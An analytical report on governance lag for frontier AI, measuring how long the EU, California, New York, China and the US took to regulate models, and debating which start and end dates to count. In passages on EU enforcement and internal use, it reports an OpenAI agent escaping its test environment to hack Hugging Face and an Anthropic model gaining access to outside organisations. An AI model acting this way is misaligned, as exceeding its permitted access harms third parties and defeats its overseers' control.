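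The accord had no deadlines until the companies and the administration agreed on them at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

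The first of these deadlines falls 268 days after the Mythos announcement. China's binding measures applied to every public chatbot provider in the country 258 days after ChatGPT's release. A voluntary instrument is therefore not always faster when the lag is measured to the date by which a company must act.

### Speed by type of instrument

In the table, the count ends at signature or issue for the American responses and at application for China's.

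| Response | Lag | Whom it bound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive, June 2026 | 3 days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Doubtful legal basis; withdrawn after 18 days |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | About a month after Mythos Preview | Companies that volunteered | No legal duty to take part |
| Executive order, June 2026 | 56 days after Mythos Preview | Federal agencies | Voluntary for developers |
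| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | 154 days after GPT-4 | All providers of public services in mainland China | Omits models not offered to the public |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 175 days after Mythos Preview | Nobody in law | First deadline 93 days after signing |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 230 days after GPT-4 | Federal agencies and, through Commerce, developers of the largest models | Revoked after 448 days |

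All six responses support the claim that governments can act within months. None is a statute, though, and the six include only cases in which a government acted, so they show that governments can respond quickly but not that they usually do. The American responses of 2026 were quicker than those of 2023, perhaps partly because officials by then had a testing body and could learn from an earlier order.

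Only China's measures were at once quick, general, binding and lasting. The American government had no comparable tool. It could stop one company's models within days by stretching export law, or invite every developer to cooperate. *Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball 2026), a podcast recorded while the White House was considering mandatory review, discusses why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require it. A president who wanted compulsory testing would probably have had to wait for Congress, which counts against the view that slowness is mostly a choice.

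Supporters of that view can answer that Congress could grant the authority but has not wanted to. Their best example is California, where Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a lighter law on frontier models, SB 53, a year later. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. California's legislature passed a bill in both years, and it took the extra year to find terms the governor would accept.

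The argument is weaker for the federal government, where no single person makes the choice. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that even within the administration, the task force behind the accord has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Even if each faction knows what it wants and is ready to act immediately, the government as a whole may be unable to pass a binding rule.

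## The case against counting from the release date

Critics and defenders of governments' record mostly start the count when a model is released. Other writers doubt that the time from release to response matters much, and they offer three independent arguments. One is that a new model does little harm until people use it, so the count should start with wide adoption. Another is that a legislature may do better to wait for evidence than to write a poor rule early. The last is that a prompt law achieves little if officials cannot see where the systems are running.

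### Harm follows use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of the adoption argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider growth in use). They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the pace at which laboratories improve their methods does not directly affect either. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

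The argument is most convincing for high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and found that most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Safety is a major reason for this slow adoption. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a new kind of model, a rule on hospital use issued three years after its release is early. But hospitals are slow partly because regulators already supervise medical devices, so slow adoption is a poor reason to relax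 that supervision.

For reasoning models, the measured lag depends heavily on the starting date. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after these models first appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5, which switches to longer reasoning automatically, raised that share sharply. If wide use is dated to GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, it began 329 days after the release of o1-preview. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, which was 324 days after o1-preview's release but five days before wide use began.

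ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this does not make it a counterexample, because "deployment is not diffusion". They say the early users were curious people trying something new, and a year later the total had apparently grown only to 200 million. They also object to the popular chart that compares ChatGPT's growth with that of older services, because social networks are of little use until other people join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription. How much people use a product matters as well. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That estimate is now more than two years old, but this September *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) still called AI "a rounding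 error in everyday life".

Hours of use are the right measure for productivity or job losses, but they are less relevant to harms to individual users, because a person can become dependent on a chatbot without any employer reorganising its work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot appears to feed a user's delusions, surprised most observers. For harms of this kind, the release date and the adoption date are nearly the same. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's first 100 million users were harmed in this way, that would be 10,000 people within two months of release.

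The adoption argument fails more completely for deliberate misuse, since a criminal with access to a model has no organisation to persuade. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became a standard part of defence even though anyone could download them. A would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can intervene at each of those points. These may be good reasons to expect less harm, but they do not justify measuring the lag from adoption.

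Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so a count that starts at adoption would not have begun by the time President Trump signed an order in response. Nor would it begin for a model that a company used only internally. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, that fast capability gains made in secret would be dangerous.

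The two camps still disagree about how quickly advanced AI would spread. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that it would spread slowly and that governments can put off preparing for less immediate risks. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can, only faster and cheaper, is in use within a decade. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI spreads.

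### Waiting for better evidence

The argument for waiting is that some of the lag is time well spent, so it applies wherever the count starts. Early rules can be badly wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that Senator Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, while the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and later had to relax the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

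But harm continues while a government waits, and the technology becomes harder to change. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) relates this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from a 1980 book on the control of technology. A technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, but by the time they are visible, people depend on it.

A simple comparison makes the trade-off explicit. Waiting is the cheaper choice if

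h × T < (p − q) × C

where

- h is the harm that a rule passed today would be expected to prevent each month, allowing for the chance that it fits badly
- T is the length of the wait in months
- p is the probability that a rule passed today fits badly, and q is the same probability after the wait
- C is the extra cost of a badly fitted rule, including wasted compliance work, useful products kept off the market and the harm it misses in later years.

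In a hypothetical case, a rule would prevent $10 million of harm a month, and the legislature is considering waiting 24 months, so the delay would cost $240 million. A rule written today has a 50% chance of fitting badly, a rule written after the wait has a 20% chance, and a bad fit costs $1 billion. Waiting therefore avoids an expected cost of 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million, which is $60 million more than the delay costs.

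Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the harm is $13 million a month, delay costs $312 million and the legislature should act now. It should also act now if waiting brings a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster that the early rule would have prevented, because that adds $100 million to the cost of delay. Acting early is also better if lawmakers can amend the rule cheaply. If a bad fit costs only $600 million, waiting saves $180 million, which is less than the $240 million it costs.

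The case for patience is also stronger if the early rule only restricts access to one model and freely downloadable models match it four months later. The rule then prevents $40 million of harm instead of $240 million. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best models by a few months at most, so they would rather spend on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They accept that even a few months can help if defenders use the time to prepare.

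Waiting also helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. If nobody collects evidence, q stays at 50%, the right-hand side is zero, and waiting saves nothing. Evidence may not be able to settle some questions. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the risk of nuclear war over the next decade, which more observation is unlikely to resolve. They think the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is more like the asteroid risk, in that research could show whether it is real. If they are wrong, the case for waiting is weaker.

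Nobody has measured h, p, q or C for a frontier-model rule, or the probability of a disaster. The AI Incident Database could help estimate h, but it takes its cases from news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. For catastrophes, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no set of similar past events or precise model to calculate from, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost when a policy restricts access to AI. Only T is observable. Most of the inputs are therefore guesses, and the formula can't settle whether the EU acted too soon or too late.

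This uncertainty makes the argument easy to abuse, because any slow government can say that it is waiting for evidence. A government that really is waiting should be able to point to things such as funded research, a system for reporting incidents or a date for deciding. The US federal government had little of this kind to point to in May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. They blame procedures and veto points that have accumulated over decades, which sounds more like an inability to act than a decision to wait.

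The argument is also narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend one another's work, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as objecting to early laws against catastrophic risks. The reviewer notes that their reasoning does not extend to harms that already exist, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Whether institutions notice, decide and reach those affected

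Liu would measure how institutions perform once a technology is in use, starting the count at a measurable change in deployment. The paper concerns embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that perceive and act in the physical world. Liu considers governance lag a deeper risk than the job losses that dominate public debate about these machines, because the lag determines whether governments can detect and limit job losses and other harms before they become entrenched. Liu divides the lag into three parts. Observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see the change, institutional lag is the time they then take to respond, and distributive lag is the time before support reaches the workers or regions that lose out. These lags often occur in sequence but need not, since wages can fall in a sector that officials observe well.

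Only a substantive response ends the count, meaning one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not qualify. By that standard, China's 2023 measures would qualify, but the White House accord of September 2026 probably would not.

Liu proposes indicators for each part. The data they would need are as follows.

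| Indicator | What it measures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting latency | Time from a deployment, or its effect on tasks, to a reliable report | Start dates, sites, model versions, responsible companies, affected tasks and report dates |
| Institutional response time | Time from a verified signal to a substantive response | The date officials verified the signal and a dated record of their decisions |
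| Distributional adjustment time | Time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support | Wages and hours before and after deployment, by task and region, and dates of payments or retraining |
| Coverage | Share of deployments that standardised reports include | The number of reported deployments and an independent estimate of the total |

Ordinary employment statistics can't supply most of this. In a warehouse, robots may take over moving goods between areas while people keep picking and packing. Employment stays the same, but the work and perhaps the hours change. Liu suggests that officials review such a case if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. These thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has validated them.

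An average response time can mislead unless it is reported with coverage, the share of deployments the regulator hears about. If companies report only a fifth of their deployments and the regulator responds to each of those within 30 days, the recorded average is at most 30 days, even though the other four fifths get no response. Leaving out those deployments distorts the average in the same way as leaving out releases that have had no response yet when counting from the release date.

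The proposal's main weakness is that the data do not exist yet. Liu gives no measured value for any of the four indicators and finds no widely adopted public system that could produce them. The available figures measure other things. For example, the world's factories had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but this figure does not show which robots run on general AI models or what tasks they took over. Liu would require large users and suppliers to file regular reports, with outside checks because companies may manipulate the numbers.

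Chatbots would be even harder to track. A warehouse operator knows how many robots it has bought, but an employee can open a chatbot in a browser without telling anyone, so even the employer may not know the total needed for the coverage figure. Governments could start with less ambitious monitoring. According to Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all want governments to build the expertise to follow how AI spreads.

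### The reply from those who count from release

Adoption is harder to date than a public release, which usually has an undisputed date. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its title with the essay, lists four stages: capabilities (language models), products (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps with AI) and adaptation (extreme personalisation). The lag would start at a different time depending on the stage chosen, and no stage begins on a particular day.

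Surveys do not remove the problem. The 2024 figures make generative AI look common when measured by the share of adults who have used it, but marginal when measured by work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most doctors used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. A researcher who can choose the measure and the cut-off can produce almost any lag. Harm is even harder to date, because an injury may come to light long after it happened, or never.

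The reply is strongest when a release cannot be undone. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download, and no later law can recall the copies. A government that wanted to test the model for dangerous capabilities before publication needed its rule in force by that day, however few people used R1 in the first week. If wide adoption took six months, counting from adoption would make a testing rule that took effect in March look several months early, even though it would have come too late to stop the release.

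## Which legal date should end the count

Measured from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, the lag depends on which legal date ends the count, and that choice can change which government looks faster. The EU's duties for model developers began to apply before California's, but California could impose penalties first.

### The AI Act, stage by stage

| Stage | Date | Days from GPT-4 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
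| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | −692 | −23 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 269 | 9 |
| Enactment | 13 June 2024 | 457 | 15 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 506 | 17 |
| Duties apply to new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 872 | 29 |
| Commission can fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | 1,237 | 41 |
| First formal information requests | 24 August 2026 | 1,259 | 41 |
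| Duties apply to models already on the market | 2 August 2027 | 1,602 | 53 |

Negotiators had settled the substance of the EU AI Act by December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. Most of the delay after that came from a two-year transition period that lawmakers wrote into the Act so that companies and regulators could prepare, and faster negotiations would not have shortened it. This period made up 731 (59%) of the 1,237 days between GPT-4's release and the start of the Commission's power to fine.

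The 29-month figure holds only for new models. Under Article 111 of the Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4 is one of those models, so the count will reach 53 months if it ends when OpenAI must comply for GPT-4 itself. By then the duty will hardly matter for GPT-4, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in April 2025. GPT-5 had no grace period because it came out five days after the duties began.

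### How general-purpose models entered the text

The lag of minus 23 months is measured to the 2021 proposal, a draft that had no rules for models like GPT-4. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. For instance, it classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. A model that can do both jobs has no single intended purpose, so the scheme had no obvious place for it. One article did cover later chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it required providers to make sure that users knew they were dealing with a machine. That duty remained in the final law and began to apply in August 2026.

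General-purpose models came into the text in steps:

- In November 2021, a compromise draft in the Council mentioned general-purpose systems for the first time, mainly to keep them outside the Act.
- On 6 December 2022, the Council adopted a position that reversed this. Requirements for high-risk systems would also cover general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, but only after the Commission had specified how. The date is six days after ChatGPT's release and 98 days before GPT-4's. Governments had been working on the text for months, so it was not a reaction to ChatGPT.
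- On 14 June 2023, 92 days after GPT-4's release, the European Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for providers of "foundation models". They would have to assess and reduce risks, document their models and register them in an EU database.
- On 8 December 2023, negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable.

The outcome of the last step was uncertain. CSIS notes that member states' governments were reluctant from the start to impose obligations on frontier developers, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

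The "proposal" could therefore come 692 days before GPT-4, 98 days before it, 92 days after it or 269 days after it. The sensible date is when the provision at issue first appeared in an institution's official position. For duties specific to model developers, that is 14 June 2023. By this measure the EU responded in three months, which is still quick, though much less impressive than a lead of almost two years.

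### The first enforcement steps

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its main powers on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists powers to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

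The office first used these powers 22 days later, on 24 August, when it sent model providers formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

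On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named two of the companies involved, reporting that Brussels wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, adds that the EU AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

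A news search turned up no fine or formal finding of a breach by 5 December 2026, so the lag to the first fine is at least 1,362 days. The lag to the first use of an enforcement power is 1,259 days.

An information request is also the mildest of the office's powers. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In a parallel procedure that the EU created in 2026 for certain AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the office can fine it for a misleading reply. For models, however, Stan reports that refusing a request can by itself lead to a fine.

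### The 2026 amendment

A law's date of application can change even after the law has entered into force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

| Duties | Old date | New date | Months from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 57 (was 41) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 65 (was 53) |
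| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 29 |
| General-purpose models already on the market | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | 53 |

In Article 113, the Act's list of dates, the amendment replaces point (a), on prohibited practices, and point (c), on high-risk systems, and adds a point (d). It leaves point (b), which contains the date for general-purpose models, unchanged. In Article 111, it similarly replaces the paragraph on older high-risk systems and leaves the one on older models. Steptoe reads the text the same way and states that the amendment does not defer the model obligations.

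One of the amendment's changes does affect products built on these models. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output in a machine-readable way, and the amendment gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to comply.

The amendment postponing the high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them was due to apply. A researcher who had recorded the official date that spring would have been wrong by 16 months. Member states' slow preparations had been a warning sign. By March 2026, only eight had reportedly told the Commission which national authority would act as the contact point for enforcement, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

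### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, 330 days after GPT-4's release. The bill would have put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 565 days after the release, and commissioned an expert report on how to regulate frontier models.

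Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was introduced on 7 January 2025 and passed the Assembly on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracker page *Artificial intelligence models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto and 930 days after GPT-4's release.

SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature, or 600 days counting from the introduction of SB 1047. There is good reason to count the two bills together, since they have the same author and the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 directly links the veto of SB 1047 to the expert report of June 2025, and that report to the new bill. But the analysis also describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, so a company that studied the earlier bill in 2024 would have prepared for several duties that never became law.

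SB 1047 gives the right date for when California's legislature took up the problem, but it should not count as the proposal of the rules in SB 53. Whether it counts as the proposal does not affect the later stages. Nobody ever had to comply with SB 1047, so a count that ends with the first binding duty continues past the veto.

SB 53's introduction date has the same defect as the date of the EU's 2021 proposal. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, so that version could not have carried out the recommendations of a report published in June. He added the main transparency duties in July, about 28 months after GPT-4's release.

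#### When SB 53 began to apply

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, although CSIS gives January 2027 as the date from which it applies. By default, a Californian statute takes effect on the first 1 January that falls at least 90 days after enactment. SB 53 was enacted on 29 September 2025, and the 90 days ended on 28 December. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no later start date for developers' duties. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date.

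January 2027 appears in the statute several times, always as a deadline for the state. By then, or from then on, state bodies must publish yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers, review whether the definition of a frontier model is still up to date, and deliver a plan for a public computing cluster. The National Law Review, a legal news site, also lists the incident reports separately as taking effect in 2027. Using CSIS's date would lengthen California's lag from 34 months to 46.

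### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect in January 2027. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, and passed it in June. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026.

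The Act therefore has two possible enactment dates, 98 days apart. New York had a signed statute in December, but everyone knew companies would have to follow a different version. Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment then brought most of the Act into line with SB 53. March 2026 is the better date for a developer planning its compliance work.

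Smaller disagreements are common. Wiley dates the amendment's introduction to 6 January 2026, while Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* gives 8 January as the start of the process. A two-day difference is negligible in a lag of three years, but it would matter for a response like the American export directive of June 2026, which came three days after the release of the models it covered.

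In days from GPT-4's release, the three laws compare as follows.

| Stage | EU AI Act, new general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 457 | 930 | 1,011 or 1,109 |
| Duties apply | 872 | 1,024 | 1,389 (scheduled) |
| Penalties possible | 1,237 | 1,024 | 1,389 (scheduled) |

The EU enacted its law 473 days before California did, and its duties began to apply 152 days before California's. Yet California's Attorney General could seek penalties 213 days before the Commission could impose a fine, because SB 53 has no separate grace period for enforcement. The table therefore supports both "Europe regulated first" and "California enforced first", if "enforced" means having the power to penalise rather than using it.

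### What each date is good for

The date on which a provision first appears in an official draft is evidence of when a government recognised that a new kind of model might need rules. But a draft takes little effort to produce and binds nobody, and even a bill that passes both chambers can be vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

Enactment is the natural end date for a count that measures legal certainty, provided that the text is specific and does not change. The AI Act met neither condition fully. CSIS points out that the Act's duties for the most capable models are broadly worded, with the detail left to a Code of Practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, 13 months after enactment and 23 days before the duties applied. Companies with high-risk systems knew their deadline for two years, but it was changed in the last week.

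The application date is the best simple indicator of changed conduct, because from that day a company that carries on as before may be breaking the law. But conduct can change earlier. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently. For those companies, the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory and more uniform, so 1,024 days overstates how long they took to start publishing. Conduct can also change later than the law requires, or not at all. Finding out would mean comparing what companies tested and published before and after the application date, which is much more work than looking up the date.

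For deterrence, the start of enforcement powers matters more. A company that weighs the risk of a penalty will consider roughly

expected penalty = p × F

where p is the probability that the authority imposes a fine and F is the size of the fine. Before August 2026, p was zero for breaches of the AI Act's model duties. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, F can now be as high as €300 million. If the company puts the chance of such a fine at 1%, the expected penalty is €3 million, and at 20% it is €60 million. The date on which the power begins shows only that p is no longer zero.

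Companies will learn more about p from the first cases and the regulator's resources. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models. The 2026 amendment added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources but did not specify an amount.

F varies as well. California had penalties available sooner than the EU, but they are much weaker. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and its main duties cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, compared with at least 3% in the EU.

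OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when the EU's duties had applied for almost a year but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. The company did not intend the incident, so the power to fine might not have prevented it. But the timing shows that a count ending in August 2025 treats the EU's response as complete before the Commission could fine a breach.

If a comparison has room for only one figure, the most defensible end date is the application date of the particular duty. It is the first day the law requires anything of a developer, and official texts usually give it. Where enforcement powers start later, as in the EU, their start date belongs next to it.

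### Laws that do not apply yet

An average that excludes cases where the response has not happened yet understates the typical lag. The bias is worst for recent models, because only the quickest responses to them can have happened by now.

Suppose that five laws respond to five different models, released at different times.

| Law | Months since the model's release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Began to apply |
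| B | 18 | Still pending |
| C | 24 | Began to apply |
| D | 36 | Began to apply |
| E | 40 | Still pending |

The number is the final lag for A, C and D, and the wait so far for B and E. The three completed laws have a mean and median lag of 24 months. Counting B and E as if they began to apply today raises the mean to 26 months, which is still too low because their final lags will be longer than their waits so far.

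Survival analysis handles this properly. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, keeps each pending case in the calculation for as long as anyone has observed it and then removes it. The estimated share of laws still pending after time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time, up to t, at which a law began to apply. In each factor, d is the number of laws that began to apply at that time and n is the number still under observation and pending just before it.

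At month 12, one of the five laws begins to apply, which leaves 4/5, or 80%, pending. Law B leaves the calculation at month 18 because its status after that is unknown. At month 24, one of the three remaining laws begins to apply, and the share pending falls to 80% × 2/3, or about 53%. At month 36, one of the last two begins to apply, and the share falls to about 27%. The median lag is therefore 36 months, when the share first drops to 50% or below. Leaving out the pending laws had given a median of 24 months.

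The estimator cannot give a full average because nobody knows how long E will take. It also assumes that the pending laws are otherwise like the rest. This is reasonable if B is pending only because its model is recent, but if B's legislature does not intend to pass it, the true median is probably higher than the estimate.

The same correction matters for real laws. For each jurisdiction's first lasting rule that binds AI developers, the count runs from GPT-4's release to the day the rule's duties apply. It is 154 days for China's Interim Measures, 872 for the EU's model duties and 1,024 for California's SB 53. New York's law and a federal American statute were still pending on 5 December 2026, after 1,362 days. The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 does not count as lasting, because President Trump revoked the order. The three completed cases average 683 days. Including the two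 pending cases at their minimum raises the average to at least 955 days and the median from 872 days to 1,024.

These five cases are hand-picked and cover very different rules, so they are weak evidence about governments in general. But they show that pending laws are too common to leave out. New York's law should count as pending until 1 January 2027, even though the statute sets that date, because the EU changed the statutory date for its high-risk duties six days before they were due.

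California's count should continue past the veto of SB 1047 and end in January 2026, when SB 53 began to apply. Recording the veto as a response would give California a lag of 565 days for a bill that never became law, and dropping it from the data at the veto would discard the 459 days before SB 53 applied.

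## Which model date should start the count

Every lag reported so far starts on the day a developer released or announced a model. By then the developer has usually had the model for months. For GPT-4, five events could start the count. The table shows the lag from each to 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

| Event | Date | Days to the EU's duties |
|---|---|---|
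| End of training | August 2022 | About 1,080 |
| Internal use | About September 2022 | About 1,050 |
| Restricted access | 7 February 2023 | 907 |
| Public release | 14 March 2023 | 872 |
| Release in the EU | 14 March 2023 | 872 |

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026. Restricted access came five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, through a preview of Microsoft's search engine Bing that ran on GPT-4.

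The earliest date adds about seven months to a lag of 29 months, so the EU looks slow either way. The choice of date matters more for fast responses such as Executive Order 14110, which came 230 days after GPT-4's release but about 410 days after OpenAI's staff gained access to the model. Developers' head start over the public now seems shorter. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

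The events do not always happen in the order the table lists them. For example, Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. The end of training is therefore a poor starting point, and developers seldom publish that date.

No single date suits every rule, because rules govern different events. A duty to tell users they are talking to a machine matters once people in the country can use the chatbot, while a duty to test for dangerous capabilities matters as soon as anyone uses the model, including the developer's own staff.

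### Use inside the company

A count that starts at public release would never have begun for one of the models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because that model had no release date. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, carried out the attack while looking for answers to a security test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

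Whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company depends on a distinction between models and systems. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do something. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that place a system on the market or "put it into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, so read alone, it leaves out a model used only internally.

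Pistillo argues that Recital 97 closes most of this gap. Under it, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. A model can do little inside a company without such a system. A coding agent, for instance, needs access to files and computers. Most internal use would therefore bring a model under the Act, provided there is some link to the EU, such as staff in a European office who use the system or its output.

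The same recital also supports the opposite view. It exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that the Act generally does not apply to internal models that meet both conditions. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its internal use fails either condition. A model that helps write the code for a company's next commercial model might count as essential to that product, but the recital provides no test for this.

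Two exemptions in Article 2 add to the uncertainty. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. On Pistillo's narrow reading, the research exemption would cover a small model built to study how neural networks work, but not one that improves the company's next product. The testing exemption would end once staff start using the model. Pistillo still calls it an open question how the Act applies to internal models.

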